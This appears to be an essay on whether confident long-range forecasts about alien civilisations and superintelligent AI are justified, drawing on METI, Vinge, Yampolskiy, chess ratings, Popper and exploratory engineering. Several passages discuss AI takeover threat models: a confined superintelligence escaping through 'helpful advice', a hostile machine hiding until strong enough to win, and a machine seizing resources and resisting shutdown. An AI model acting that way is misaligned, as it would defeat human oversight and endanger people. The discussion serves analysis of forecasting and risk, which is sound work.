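# How far confident long-range predictions about advanced minds and civilisations can be justified

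## What is being forecast, and which decisions depend on it

Forecasts about advanced minds and civilisations concern beings far more capable than present-day humanity. These beings may be biological, such as the inhabitants of a planet whose technology is millions of years older than ours, or artificial, such as a machine that outthinks people at nearly everything. Nobody has met either kind, but people still make forecasts about them, often confidently. Some are sure that an old civilisation would be kind, some that a clever machine would seize power, and some that nobody can know anything about either.

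Most of these forecasts are long-range. The term has no agreed cut-off, though EA Forum's *Long-range forecasting*, a short encyclopaedia entry, mentions ten years ahead as one common threshold. Forecasts about other civilisations can extend thousands or millions of years ahead.

### Two decisions

One decision is whether to send signals to possible civilisations. Since the 1960s, astronomers working on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) have looked and listened for signs of technology beyond Earth, but have found none so far. They do not transmit. Messaging extraterrestrial intelligence (METI) means deliberately sending a signal before anyone has detected a civilisation to receive it. The Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico sent one towards the star cluster M13 in 1974, and other senders had added about a dozen by 2017, according to Paul Gilster, who writes the interstellar-exploration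 site Centauri Dreams. The International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026) covers replies to a confirmed signal but not METI.

The decision to send a message to extraterrestrials has to rest on a forecast of how unknown recipients would react, because the sender cannot watch the message's effect and adjust. In *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?* (2011), Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman note that an exchange with a planet only 50 light years away would take a century. The star cluster M13 is more than 20,000 light years away, so the people who approve a transmission to it will not live to learn whether that was wise, and they cannot call the signal back.

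The other decision is how far to hold back the building of superintelligence, an artificial mind much better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Definitions vary, which matters once someone proposes a rule. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) describes a call from the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, to prohibit the technology until scientists agree that it is safe and the public wants it. Hardin's threshold is a machine that outperforms all humans at "most cognitive tasks". The blogger thezvi reprinted the call's preamble in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, and the wording there is "essentially all cognitive tasks", a stricter threshold that a machine could reach well after it had reached Hardin's.

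Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, favours one of the milder proposals, which is to continue AI development at a slower pace. He runs the AI company Anthropic and so has a stake in the answer, but one of his points applies to forecasting in general. He rejects the picture of AI development as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the people who build and govern the machines can change the odds. A machine's goals depend partly on how people train it, so forecasting what it will do partly means forecasting what people will do. METI is different, because nobody on Earth can change the character of whatever lives around another star before the signal arrives.

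Gilster discusses a magazine article on METI by the writer Steven Johnson, who nevertheless groups METI with superintelligent computers. Johnson gives both as examples of a "special class of decisions that potentially create extinction-level risk", for which he wants some new form of global oversight. Both decisions are also hard in practice because somebody has to act, or hold back, based on a forecast about beings nobody has met, and holding back means losing any help they would have given.

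### Five kinds of forecast

A sentence like "they would be friendly" or "it would take over" runs several forecasts together. It helps to pull them apart.

| Kind of forecast | About a distant civilisation | About a superintelligence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Possibility: what physics allows | Could it travel between the stars? | How fast could it think on the best possible hardware? |
| Goals: what the being wants | Does it care about anyone but itself? | What is it trying to bring about? |
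| Actions: what it does | Would it answer a message, or send a probe? | Would it copy itself, or hide its plans? |
| Outcome: what results | Would contact leave humans better or worse off? | Would people still be in charge afterwards? |
| Timing: when | When would an answer arrive? | In which year would such a machine exist? |

Three test claims, all of which people make with some confidence, belong in different rows:

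- Claim A: a civilisation a million years older than ours would be peaceful.
- Claim B: a machine far cleverer than people would seek resources and resist being switched off.
- Claim C: an advanced civilisation could cross the galaxy.

Claim A is mostly about goals. There is some reasoning behind a figure as large as its million years. Johnson imagines a civilisation whose timetable differs from ours by 0.1% of the age of the universe, which is about 14 billion years. If it is behind us, it has no radio and can't answer, but if it is ahead, it has had radio for some 14 million years, compared with about a century for humans. So any civilisation that picks up a message is probably much older than ours, unless, as Gilster objects, technical progress tends to stall on a plateau or civilisations share no common timetable.

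The inference from "older" to "peaceful" needs separate support. Gilster suspects that people make it because they think their own civilisation is debased and assume, with no data either way, that an older one must have outgrown such faults. "Peaceful" also has to be defined before the claim can be tested. A usable definition is that the civilisation would not use force against weaker ones except in defence.

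Claim B is about actions. Its defenders argue that almost any final goal gives a machine reasons to gather resources and keep running, and they do not usually say what that goal would be. If the argument is sound, someone could be confident of B without knowing the machine's final goal.

Claim C concerns possibility alone, and the arithmetic is short. Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026), in *The Search for Technosignatures*, a review of the signs that alien technology might leave, take the Milky Way to be 100,000 light years across. At a tenth of the speed of light,

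100,000 light years ÷ 0.1 light years per year = 1,000,000 years.

The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, so one long-lived civilisation could have crossed the galaxy 4,500 times since the planet formed. Exploring the galaxy star by star takes longer. Vidal and colleagues cite estimates from 50 million to a billion years, which is still short compared with the galaxy's age of about 13 billion years.

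### Why confidence in one kind does not carry over

A reader can accept C, and every number in the calculation, without concluding that humans are alone in the universe. Michael Hart in 1975 and Frank Tipler in 1980 drew that conclusion from expansion models of this sort, arguing that others could have reached us by now and that there is no trace of them. Their argument also requires that some civilisation wants to spread and does so, that its probes come here, and that we are able to notice them. Vidal and colleagues reject the last of these steps, because people have barely looked for probes or for traces of a visit.

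Each extra step lowers confidence in a forecast. If someone gives each of four steps a 90 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the chance that all four hold is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66 per cent. At 70 per cent a step, it is 24 per cent.

Baum and colleagues think that a civilisation able to contact us would very probably be strong enough to destroy us, and they infer that contact would go as that civilisation wished, "whatever those [desires] might be". It could use its strength to destroy humanity or to solve many of our problems, and a better estimate of that strength would not help us predict which it would choose.

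A civilisation's goals do not determine its effect on us either. Baum and colleagues distinguish a selfish civilisation, which pursues its own interest, from a universalist one, which gives equal weight to whatever it values wherever that occurs. A universalist civilisation might still harm us if it valued the total amount of life and judged that humans were reducing it. A civilisation might also do harm without meaning to, which Baum and colleagues treat as a separate category.

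Confidence does not always fall from one row of the table to the next, because an outcome can be easier to forecast than the actions that produce it. We can predict that rain falling on a steep hillside will end up at the bottom without being able to predict the path of each drop. The multiplication above applies only when a forecast depends on one particular chain of steps. When many chains lead to the same outcome, the outcome can be more certain than any one of them.

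Timing can stay open even when the rest is fairly clear. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, offer the comparison of structural engineers, who cannot name the day on which a house will slide down a hill but can estimate how fast the risk rises with the slope, the soil and the depth of the foundations. If an event has probability f in any one year, and the years are independent, the probability that it happens at least once in T years is

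1 − (1 − f)^T.

An event with a 1 per cent chance of happening each year has a 63.4 per cent chance of happening within a century. So someone who says "it will probably happen" and someone who says "it won't happen this year" may hold the same view. People can also act without predicting a date. The 1,386 employees of AI companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) say it is hard to predict how much automated research will speed up AI development, but they still ask for the means to slow it.

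### What would justify confidence

A sound argument from known regularities can justify confidence in a forecast. The case for C rests on a distance that astronomers have measured and a speed well below that of light, so it can be made even though nobody has watched a spacecraft cross the galaxy. The remaining questions are mostly about engineering, such as whether a craft, or a chain of craft that build their successors, could keep going for so long.

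Confidence can also come from a record of success on similar questions. An insurer with decades of experience can price fire insurance well without being able to explain any particular fire. Eclipse forecasts have both kinds of support, since astronomers understand the mechanics and their past forecasts have been accurate.

Neither is easy to get for beings nobody has met. An argument from regularities works only if the regularities still hold in the new case, and a pattern in human history may hold only for primates. A record of success requires forecasts that somebody can mark right or wrong. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* found that many old forecasts fail this requirement. For example, we can check the 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000, but not the 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be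 in use between 1972 and 1988, because the forecasters did not say how accurate a reliable forecast has to be. Claims A and B, as people usually state them, look more like the weather forecast than the population one.

### How to state and score a forecast

A probability here is a degree of belief, meaning how strongly someone expects something to happen, on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who gives rain tomorrow a probability of 70 per cent is as confident of rain as of drawing a red ball at random from a bag of seven red balls and three white ones. People can also have degrees of belief about events that can happen only once, such as rain tomorrow or first contact.

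The base rate is how often events of a given kind have happened in comparable past cases. If 10 out of 100 states changed their borders in the last 25 years, then 10 per cent is a sensible starting estimate of the chance that any one state will do so in the next 25, before the forecaster has looked at its politics. Claim A has no comparable cases, because nobody has observed any civilisation older than ours. A forecaster can use a base rate from human societies, but then has to argue that those societies are comparable to older civilisations.

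Forecasts are ideally calibrated when events with a predicted probability p happen about that share of the time, according to *Anchor Attention for Hybrid Crowd Forecasts Aggregation* (2020), a paper on pooling forecasts. For example, if a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance of rain on many different days, it rains on about seven in ten of them.

Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. A forecaster who thought Pakistan and North Korea were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons than Ireland or Iceland showed discrimination, though Tetlock and colleagues note that this was an easy judgment.

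A forecaster can be well calibrated without discriminating between likely and unlikely events. In a town where it rains on 30 days in 100, someone who says "30 per cent" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella that day. Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, a set of notes on Tetlock's book of that name, calls this type the fence sitter. A better forecaster might say "60 per cent" on 40 of the days, 24 of which turn out wet, and "10 per cent" on the other 60, of which 6 do. These forecasts are just as well calibrated, and they also separate the likely wet days from the likely dry ones. Even the fence sitter had to know how often it rains in the town, and nobody has the equivalent figure for old civilisations or superintelligent machines.

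Two extreme views would make this analysis unnecessary. One is that people can know nothing about minds so far above their own. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made this idea famous with the image of a horizon past which prediction fails, and Tetlock and colleagues describe a similar attitude to long-range political forecasting, which they call Radical Skepticism. The other is that the main outcome is obvious, for instance that any civilisation that lasts long enough must have become kind, or that any superintelligence must end in catastrophe. Baum and colleagues found that many earlier writers on contact with extraterrestrials had assumed one particular scenario that reflected their own hopes and fears.

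## Whether a mind cleverer than ours can be predicted at all

Vinge set out his horizon in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA symposium. He expected people to create minds more intelligent than humans within about thirty years. Those minds would drive technical progress, partly by designing still cleverer minds. He called this change the Singularity, a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He could describe what would happen a month or two later only by analogy with the rise of humankind among the animals.

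Part of his evidence came from fiction. Writers who tried to work out in detail what technology might do were running into "an opaque wall across the future", and the wall was getting closer. But a novelist has a harder job than a forecaster, because a novelist has to supply a superhuman character's ideas and can't supply better ones than their own. A forecaster who only wants to know whether people would still be in charge afterwards may not need those ideas.

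Vinge thought most people speculating about minds cleverer than ours wrongly imagined a human-like mind that merely runs faster. He expected a cleverer mind to differ in kind, and asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would ever arrive at a human insight. It probably wouldn't. But a dog can learn when its owner will feed it without understanding the job that pays for the food, so the comparison doesn't show that we could predict nothing about a cleverer mind.

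Vinge himself made forecasts about minds beyond his horizon. He expected them to exchange information far faster than speech allows, and to copy and merge parts of themselves. He was also sure that nobody could keep such a mind confined. He compared it to a person locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally led to freedom. Vinge could predict the escape without knowing what the advice would be, which would be impossible if nothing past the horizon could be known.

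In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) quotes two replies to Vinge. The philosopher Nick Bostrom expected a superintelligence to spread through space in a growing sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He added that if several such minds competed, economics would predict some of their behaviour. The physicist Michael Nielsen argued more modestly that forecasters could at least rule out some possibilities, such as those that violate the laws of physics. Nielsen's claim is safer, because Bostrom's sphere assumes that the superintelligence wants to spread.

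### What Yampolskiy's proof rules out

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, tries to prove a limit that Vinge only described. By unpredictability he means that people cannot "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions a cleverer system will take, even if they know its final goals. His proof works by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
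2. That person can then make the same decisions, by working out what the superintelligence would do and doing it.
3. Someone who can make the same decisions is as clever as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is, by definition, cleverer than any person. So the supposition is false.

Step 3 follows only if the person predicts all, or nearly all, of the decisions. Predicting a few proves nothing about cleverness, since even a beginner can predict a world chess champion's move with certainty when the champion is in check and has only one legal reply. The proof therefore shows that people will get some of a superintelligence's decisions wrong, but not which ones or how many. Yampolskiy accepts this, and says that statistical prediction can still do better than chance. He himself forecasts that all sufficiently intelligent agents will come to share certain intermediate goals.

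Another weakness of step 3 is that people can predict decisions they could not have come up with themselves. Someone who has read a general's battle plan can predict the general's orders without being any good at war. A commenter on *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopaedia of AI alignment, raised a similar point about Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. In principle, a person with pencil and paper could work through all of its computations and arrive at its next move, though this would take impossibly long. The entry covers only prediction "without machine aid", and only domains too complicated for perfect play. Within those limits, and leaving aside leaked plans, it seems right that people cannot predict all the moves of a better player by unaided thinking.

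The exception for copies matters more for machines than for aliens, because engineers can run a machine in a test and watch what it does, but nobody can run a copy of a distant civilisation. The machine's behaviour may still change outside the test.

Yampolskiy also cites results from computer science that sound more sweeping than they are. Rice's theorem shows that no single method can decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given non-trivial behaviour. It doesn't rule out answering the question for a particular program. For example, a program whose only instruction is to print "7" will not print "8". Another result is that some processes are computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to learn exactly what they will do is to run them. But Israeli and Goldenfeld, whom Yampolskiy quotes, studied such processes in cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change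 according to simple rules. They found that some become predictable when the observer describes only the large-scale pattern.

### How chess separates moves from results

Vingean uncertainty means being unsure what a cleverer agent will do while being fairly sure what result it will bring about. The usual example is a game against Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, use this example in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point out that they could not predict Stockfish's moves against them but could easily predict that it would win.

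Chess players can put numbers on this. The Elo system turns a player's past results into a rating. If one player's rating is d points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. For a lead of 400 points, 10^(−1) is 0.1, and 1 divided by 1.1 is about 0.91. For 800 points, 10^(−2) is 0.01, and the expected score is about 0.99.

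| Rating lead | Expected score per game | Points the stronger player drops in 1,000 games |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.50 | 500 |
| 200 | 0.76 | 240 |
| 400 | 0.91 | 91 |
| 800 | 0.99 | 10 |
| 1,200 | 0.999 | 1 |

The formula does not include the players' moves. As the gap in skill widens, the weaker player gets worse at guessing the stronger player's next move, but the result becomes more certain.

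An observer can predict who will win a chess game without being able to predict the moves, even though the moves determine the result. Suppose the chess engine Stockfish has 20 legal moves and an observer, with no idea which it will choose, gives each a probability of 5 per cent. The observer would give the same probabilities for a player who picks moves with a 20-sided die, yet would expect Stockfish to win and the player with the die to lose badly. The 5 per cent figures leave out the observer's knowledge that a surprising move by Stockfish is probably a good one.

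Even when the gap in ratings is large, a win for the stronger player is only very probable. ChessBase's *The 1858-Rated Kid Who Beat a Super-GM* (2026) covers a game in which Pakornnarong Liukasemsarn, a young Thai player, beat the grandmaster Andrey Esipenko. "Super-grandmaster" usually means a rating of about 2700. The Elo formula gives someone rated 1858 about 0.8 points per hundred games against a 2700 player, so some upsets are bound to happen over enough games.

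The formula is less trustworthy at the extremes. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal estimates their own rating at about 1100 and Stockfish 14's at 3549, which gives them roughly one chance in 1.3 million. titotal thinks the true chance is probably much lower, about the same as the chance of stumbling on a bug in the program, which the formula doesn't account for. When a model gives a probability that small, the true probability may depend mostly on things the model leaves out.

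### What the chess example relies on

A forecaster who predicts that Stockfish will win at chess knows its goal and the rules, and has a record of its past games. Skill can also make a large difference in chess. A forecaster trying to predict an unknown mind may lack some or all of these advantages.

Knowing that an agent is skilled can make a forecast worse if its goal is unknown. In losing chess, a player wins by losing all their pieces. Someone who mistook a strong losing-chess program for an ordinary chess program would predict the wrong winner, and would be wrong more often the stronger the program was. Claim A, about peaceful old civilisations, has the same problem, because a civilisation's great age is evidence of its competence but not of its aims.

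People can mispredict a program even when they wrote its goal themselves. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes games in which Leela, an open-source chess program, started without one of its rooks. Leela chooses its moves as if its opponent were strong enough to score 50 per cent with the extra rook. When the opening went well for a human, it therefore often allowed an early draw, even against weaker players it might have beaten. The prediction that Leela would play to win was nearly right, but it was wrong for some games.

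An advanced mind or civilisation may also have no single goal. *Book Review*, a largely favourable review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, observes that people mostly follow habits and rules of thumb rather than steering towards a chosen outcome. A civilisation contains many individuals, who may want different things. The chess example works best for a mind that consistently pursues one aim, so a forecaster who relies on it has to argue that the unknown mind does this.

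Both players in a chess game know all the rules, but people don't know all the rules of the physical world. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* imagines showing a sketch of an air conditioner to people in the eleventh century who want a cooler house. They could understand a plan to bring in cold water from the river, but they wouldn't recognise the sketch as a solution, because they didn't know the physics behind it. A cleverer mind might likewise succeed by means that people wouldn't recognise even if they saw them. Such means would make the mind more likely to reach its goal, but they would also make it harder to list what it cannot do or to foresee the side effects.

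Leela's makers can draw on more than a million games played by its versions for games with missing pieces by December 2025. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, an analysis of part of this record, suggests that people stop playing or choose a harder setting once they start winning, while those who keep losing carry on. This would make Leela look stronger than it is. For a superintelligence, nobody has a rating, so someone who compares humanity against a superintelligence to an amateur against Stockfish has assumed a gap of about 2,000 points rather than measured it.

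Some games leave almost no room for skill. A perfect player of noughts and crosses can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy. Arbital cautions that any such game takes place inside a much more complicated world. A machine with internet access might pay a bystander to punch its opponent.

### Where skill stops deciding

Chess players have long made uneven games fairer by having the stronger player start with some pieces missing. These games, called games at odds, show how much material it takes to outweigh skill.

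titotal tried several handicaps against Stockfish. When the program played without its queen, titotal lost only one game in ten. When it played without its two bishops, the results were about even. A missing rook helped much less: titotal lost about 20 games in a row before getting a draw, and needed another 30 or so to get a win. The winning method was to avoid serious mistakes and to exchange pieces at every opportunity, since a program with few pieces left has few tricks to play. titotal concludes that there is always some imbalance of resources that no amount of intelligence can overcome.

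In chess that is certainly true, because a lone king can never give checkmate. But it is hard to say how large the imbalance has to be, and strong players have misjudged it. titotal used ordinary Stockfish, while Leela has versions trained for games with missing pieces. McShane (2025) reported in *Man and machine* that one of them gave Hikaru Nakamura, then second in the world, an extra knight and beat him 14–2 in online blitz, in which each player has only a few minutes per game. Another version then gave him an extra rook. According to Kaufman, in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, Nakamura expected the larger handicap to make more of a difference, but he lost 9.5–4.5.

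Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports a harder test for the program, in which it started without its queen and its opponent started without only a knight. The organisers offered $300 to the first titled player who could win more games than they lost over 30 consecutive blitz games. Several grandmasters failed. Jeffery Xiong, whose blitz rating is above 2700, succeeded with a score of 20–14 after finishing the first day behind.

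Thinking time matters a great deal too. According to Leela Chess Zero, people in Jerusalem had 90 minutes each while Leela still moved at blitz speed. Playing without a rook, Leela won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5, scoring 22 points out of 31. Under the Elo formula, that 71 per cent score corresponds to a lead of about 155 rating points. Its opponents' average rating was 2166, so Leela performed like a player rated about 2321. With the same handicap at blitz, against some of the world's top 50 players, it had performed at 2909. Slower play therefore lowered its performance by roughly 600 points. Winning was still not easy with the extra time, since nobody beat Leela with an accuracy score below 97 per cent.

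Chess experts misjudged the value of an extra rook, despite the game's fixed rules and vast record. For decades they had thought it obvious that a master with that advantage would beat any opponent in a slow game. So it would be rash to say with confidence how large an advantage would keep people safe from a superintelligence, or that no advantage would be large enough. titotal grants that secrets, betrayals and new technology would favour the cleverer side in a real conflict. But people would have the world's armies, and the machine would depend on people for electricity. One reader replied that a hostile machine would stay hidden until it was strong enough to win. If so, much depends on how early people could detect it, and we can learn little about that from chess.

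### Whether unknown discoveries block the forecast

A different argument against long-range prediction is based on the growth of knowledge rather than on cleverness. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), a critique of the belief in laws of historical development, the philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the course of history because the growth of knowledge strongly affects it. Nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will discover, he reasoned, because stating a future discovery in full would mean making it now. He held that the same limit applies to machines, since no predictor can work out its own future results in advance.

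Unlike Yampolskiy's proof, this one does not depend on one mind being cleverer than another. If it is sound, it limits forecasts about our own descendants as much as forecasts about aliens.

The physicist David Deutsch developed the idea in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He separates prediction, which follows from a good explanation, from prophecy, which claims to know what nobody can know yet. He points out that people in 1900 had not thought of the internet or nuclear power at all, so they had no view on how likely either was. A probabilistic forecast of the twentieth century that left out both would have been of little use. Deutsch would also reject Vinge's comparison with the dog, because he argues that people can, in principle, understand anything that any other mind can, given enough time and memory. But even if he is right, being able to understand a discovery after it is made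 does not help a forecaster predict it.

Popper's argument applies to forecasts of what people will discover, but not to forecasts of limits that hold whatever they discover, or of outcomes that do not depend on new knowledge. Someone in 1900 could not have described a nuclear reactor but could have said that nobody would build a perpetual motion machine. Astronomers in 1900 could also predict that Halley's Comet would return in 1910, and no invention in the next ten years would stop it.

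Both exceptions get weaker as the mind in question gets more capable. A civilisation that could move comets could make the astronomers' predictions wrong, so fewer outcomes are independent of what it knows. A supposed limit is only as reliable as the science behind it. In 1862 the physicist Lord Kelvin argued that the Sun had almost certainly not shone for 500 million years, because no known source of heat could have lasted that long. He allowed for sources that nobody knew about, and nuclear fusion turned out to be one. Yampolskiy quotes a general form of this worry, the question of why our generation should be the first to have found the true laws of the universe.

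Popper's argument counts against both the claim that nobody will ever learn to make a superintelligence safe and the claim that engineers are sure to find a way, because each predicts whether a discovery will happen. But Popper accepted conditional predictions, which state what will happen under given conditions. Yudkowsky and Soares make one when they predict disaster only if someone builds a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" (quoted in *Book Review*). Their forecast may be wrong for other reasons, but it does not depend on what people will discover.

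### Easy calls and hard calls

*Hard Calls and Easy Calls*, the introduction to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, extends the lesson of the Stockfish game to forecasting in general. They hold that some facts about the future are easy to predict and others practically impossible, and that a good forecaster knows which are which. It is easy to predict that your lottery ticket will not win, but hard to predict which numbers will come up. An ice cube in hot water will melt, though nobody can say where each of its molecules will end up. With technology, they think it is relatively easy to predict that someone will eventually do what physics allows, and much harder to predict when.

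Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* lists the examples that the book labels with the phrase "easy call". Someone in 1975 could have predicted that future chess programs would not throw away their queens, and someone in 2006 could have predicted that a superintelligence could work out how certain proteins fold. Several examples concern the future, including that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, that it would not dutifully serve the people who made it, and that humanity would die out as a result. One call on the list was wrong, because the flight attendant Vesna Vulović would have seemed certain to die when her airliner came apart in mid-air in 1972, but she survived.

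The predictions on the list are easy for different reasons. A lottery that draws 6 numbers from 49 has 13,983,816 possible combinations, which the organisers take care to make equally likely, so the prediction requires only counting and no knowledge of anyone's goals. The Stockfish prediction depends on a known goal and a long record. The extinction prediction has no such record, and it is made without any claim to know the machine's goal.

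The main objection to using chess as a model is that someone still has to say what the AI is steering toward. The book's website states that the smarter an AI is, the easier it is to predict that it will reach "whatever destination" that is. The book, as *Book Review* quotes it, gives the example of a car that ends up at a supermarket, which is a success if the driver wanted groceries and a failure if the driver was trying to get to an emergency room. The book also calls the preferences of a mature AI "practically impossible to predict". Together, these claims imply that the AI would get what it wants, but that nobody knows what it would want.

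The argument that a cleverer machine would be fatal for people resembles the prediction that a lottery ticket will lose, which we can make without knowing which numbers will be drawn. We don't need to know which goal the machine will have if almost every goal it might have would be fatal. That would follow if machines with very different goals would seize the same resources, a claim known as instrumental convergence, and if training rarely produced one of the harmless exceptions. The comparison is weakest on training, because a lottery gives every ticket the same chance, whereas developers are trying to pick out the rare good goals. They may fail, but we can't tell how often by counting the possible goals.

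Another objection, made in Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, is that the authors' account of intelligence as the ability to predict and steer the world merges understanding with acting. *IABIED Paradigm Confusion and Overconfidence* proposes building AI systems that predict far better than people do but are weak at steering. If engineers can keep the two abilities apart, Stockfish is a poor model for such a system, because Stockfish is designed solely to steer a game towards a win.

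A system that only makes predictions might also be easier to anticipate. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, another page on the book's website, gives the example of AI systems that predict the next picture from a webcam pointed at the sky. Almost any competent system will predict blue, grey or black, and none will predict plaid. When people can work out the right answer to a question, they can also predict what a cleverer mind will answer. This doesn't work for goals, because equally clever minds can want different things.

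Reviewers who take the danger seriously still find the book too confident. *Book Review* would put "probably" before "dies" in the book's title. Quirk thinks the comparisons with physics make the conclusion sound almost as certain as a natural law, and that the argument doesn't justify that certainty. Quirk agrees that machines will greatly surpass human minds and that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, but is less persuaded that it would decide to.

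## Forecasting technology from physical and mathematical limits

Some forecasts about advanced civilisations hold regardless of what those civilisations want. If nothing travels faster than light, no civilisation can answer a message sooner than light could make the round trip. Such forecasts can reach millions of years ahead, because the laws of physics seem to stay the same over that time.

An upper bound is a level of ability that nothing can exceed, such as the speed of light for travel. A lower bound is a level that can be reached, though the true limit may be far higher. NASA's Parker Solar Probe passed the Sun at about 190 kilometres a second in 2024, so spacecraft can go at least that fast.

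Lower bounds on what technology can achieve are usually easier to establish than upper bounds. One workable method is enough for a lower bound, whereas establishing an upper bound requires ruling out every method, including those nobody has thought of. A new discovery might also reveal a way round a supposed upper bound, but it won't make a working method fail.

### Exploratory engineering

The engineer K. Eric Drexler coined the term "exploratory engineering" for using known physics to find a lower bound on what a future technology could achieve, without knowing how it will be built. According to LessWrong's *Exploratory engineering* (2010), a design in this field leads to an understanding of what a future manufacturing process could produce, whereas a design in ordinary engineering leads to a product.

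Drexler's example is the rocket. In a passage reprinted in Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009), he points out that early twentieth-century engineers lacked the skills and metalworking techniques to build large space vehicles, although the physics of rocket propulsion was well understood. The Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky had published the main equation in 1903:

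final speed = exhaust speed × ln(starting mass ÷ final mass).

To reach orbit, a rocket must be able to gain about 9.4 kilometres a second of speed, including an allowance for gravity and air resistance. Hydrogen burning in oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres a second. The starting mass therefore has to be e^(9.4/4.4), or about 8.5, times the final mass, so fuel and oxygen make up 88 per cent of the rocket at launch. That is difficult but not unreasonable, and a rocket that drops its empty tanks on the way up needs less fuel and oxygen. Someone with these numbers in 1903 could have concluded that spaceflight was possible, but could not have built the rocket or predicted that the first satellite would launch in 1957.

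To keep the method conservative, the designer uses only established physics, assumes unfavourable values for anything uncertain, and leaves wide safety margins. Ordinary engineers can rarely overdesign this much, because a competitor will sell something lighter or cheaper, but an exploratory design doesn't have to compete. The designer also doesn't claim that anyone will build it.

Drexler used the method to study machines that would build objects with atomic precision. He introduced the idea to general readers in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and worked out the engineering in detail in *Nanosystems* (1992). In an interview with Open Philanthropy (2015), he said that the earlier book used a less conservative standard of proof and covered a wider range of possibilities, and that critics sometimes treat an objection to one book as an objection to the other. Readers of a claim about "what nanotechnology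 could do" therefore need to know which standard its author applied.

Even the stricter work remains in dispute. Between 2001 and 2003, the Nobel laureate chemist Richard Smalley argued that basic physical principles made Drexler's machines impossible. He objected that the "fingers" of a device that handles single atoms would be too thick to fit in the space available, and that the atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that his designs had no such fingers, and that living cells already contain molecular machines that assemble other molecules. In a 2006 report, the US National Academy of Sciences did not treat Smalley's case as decisive, but called for experiments. Open Philanthropy finds little consensus on whether manufacturing with such machines is feasible.

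The rocket argument needed only one equation and a few measured quantities. A molecular factory needs many kinds of parts to work together, and a wide margin on each part doesn't help if the designer has overlooked a necessary part or a possible failure. Exploratory engineering is therefore most convincing when the design is simple or when nature already contains something similar.

### Crossing the galaxy

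Claim C, that an advanced civilisation could cross the galaxy, needs only a lower bound. At a tenth of the speed of light, a crossing would take about a million years. The galaxy is about 13 billion years old, which is enough time for 13,000 such crossings.

This allows for very slow progress. Suppose that each craft travels ten light years in 100 years and then stops to build its successor. Crossing 100,000 light years takes 10,000 of these hops. With stops of 1,000 years the total is 11 million years, and with stops of 100,000 years it is still only about a billion. Even at the speed of the Voyager 1 probe, about 17 kilometres a second, the crossing would take about 1.8 billion years, ignoring the motions of the stars.

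Energy is a harder requirement. The kinetic energy of each kilogram is

(γ − 1)c², where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²),

v is the craft's speed and c is the speed of light. At half the speed of light γ is about 1.155, and the energy is about 1.4 × 10^16 joules per kilogram. A one-gigawatt power station would take about 160 days to produce that much. At a tenth of the speed of light the figure is about 4.5 × 10^14 joules, or five days' output. These are minimum figures, since no launcher is perfectly efficient and the craft may need more energy to slow down.

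No chemical rocket could reach a tenth of light speed. A rocket burning hydrogen would need a starting mass greater than its final mass by a factor with almost 3,000 digits, and the visible universe contains far too little matter for that. But this limit applies only to chemical rockets. A reflective sail pushed by a laser in its home system would carry no fuel.

Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg extended this kind of analysis to travel between galaxies in *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013). In the project they describe, automated factories take Mercury apart to build solar collectors around the Sun, and the collectors then power the launch of self-copying probes towards every galaxy still within reach. The Sun would supply the energy for the launches in roughly six hours. They also examined how the probes could slow down and survive collisions, which are a serious problem because at a tenth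 of light speed, a dust grain of a millionth of a gram hits with the energy of about 100 grams of TNT. They concluded that the project would be fairly easy for a civilisation that already used most of its star's output, and that probes from millions of other galaxies could have reached us by now. If they are even roughly right, physics allows travel much farther than across a single galaxy.

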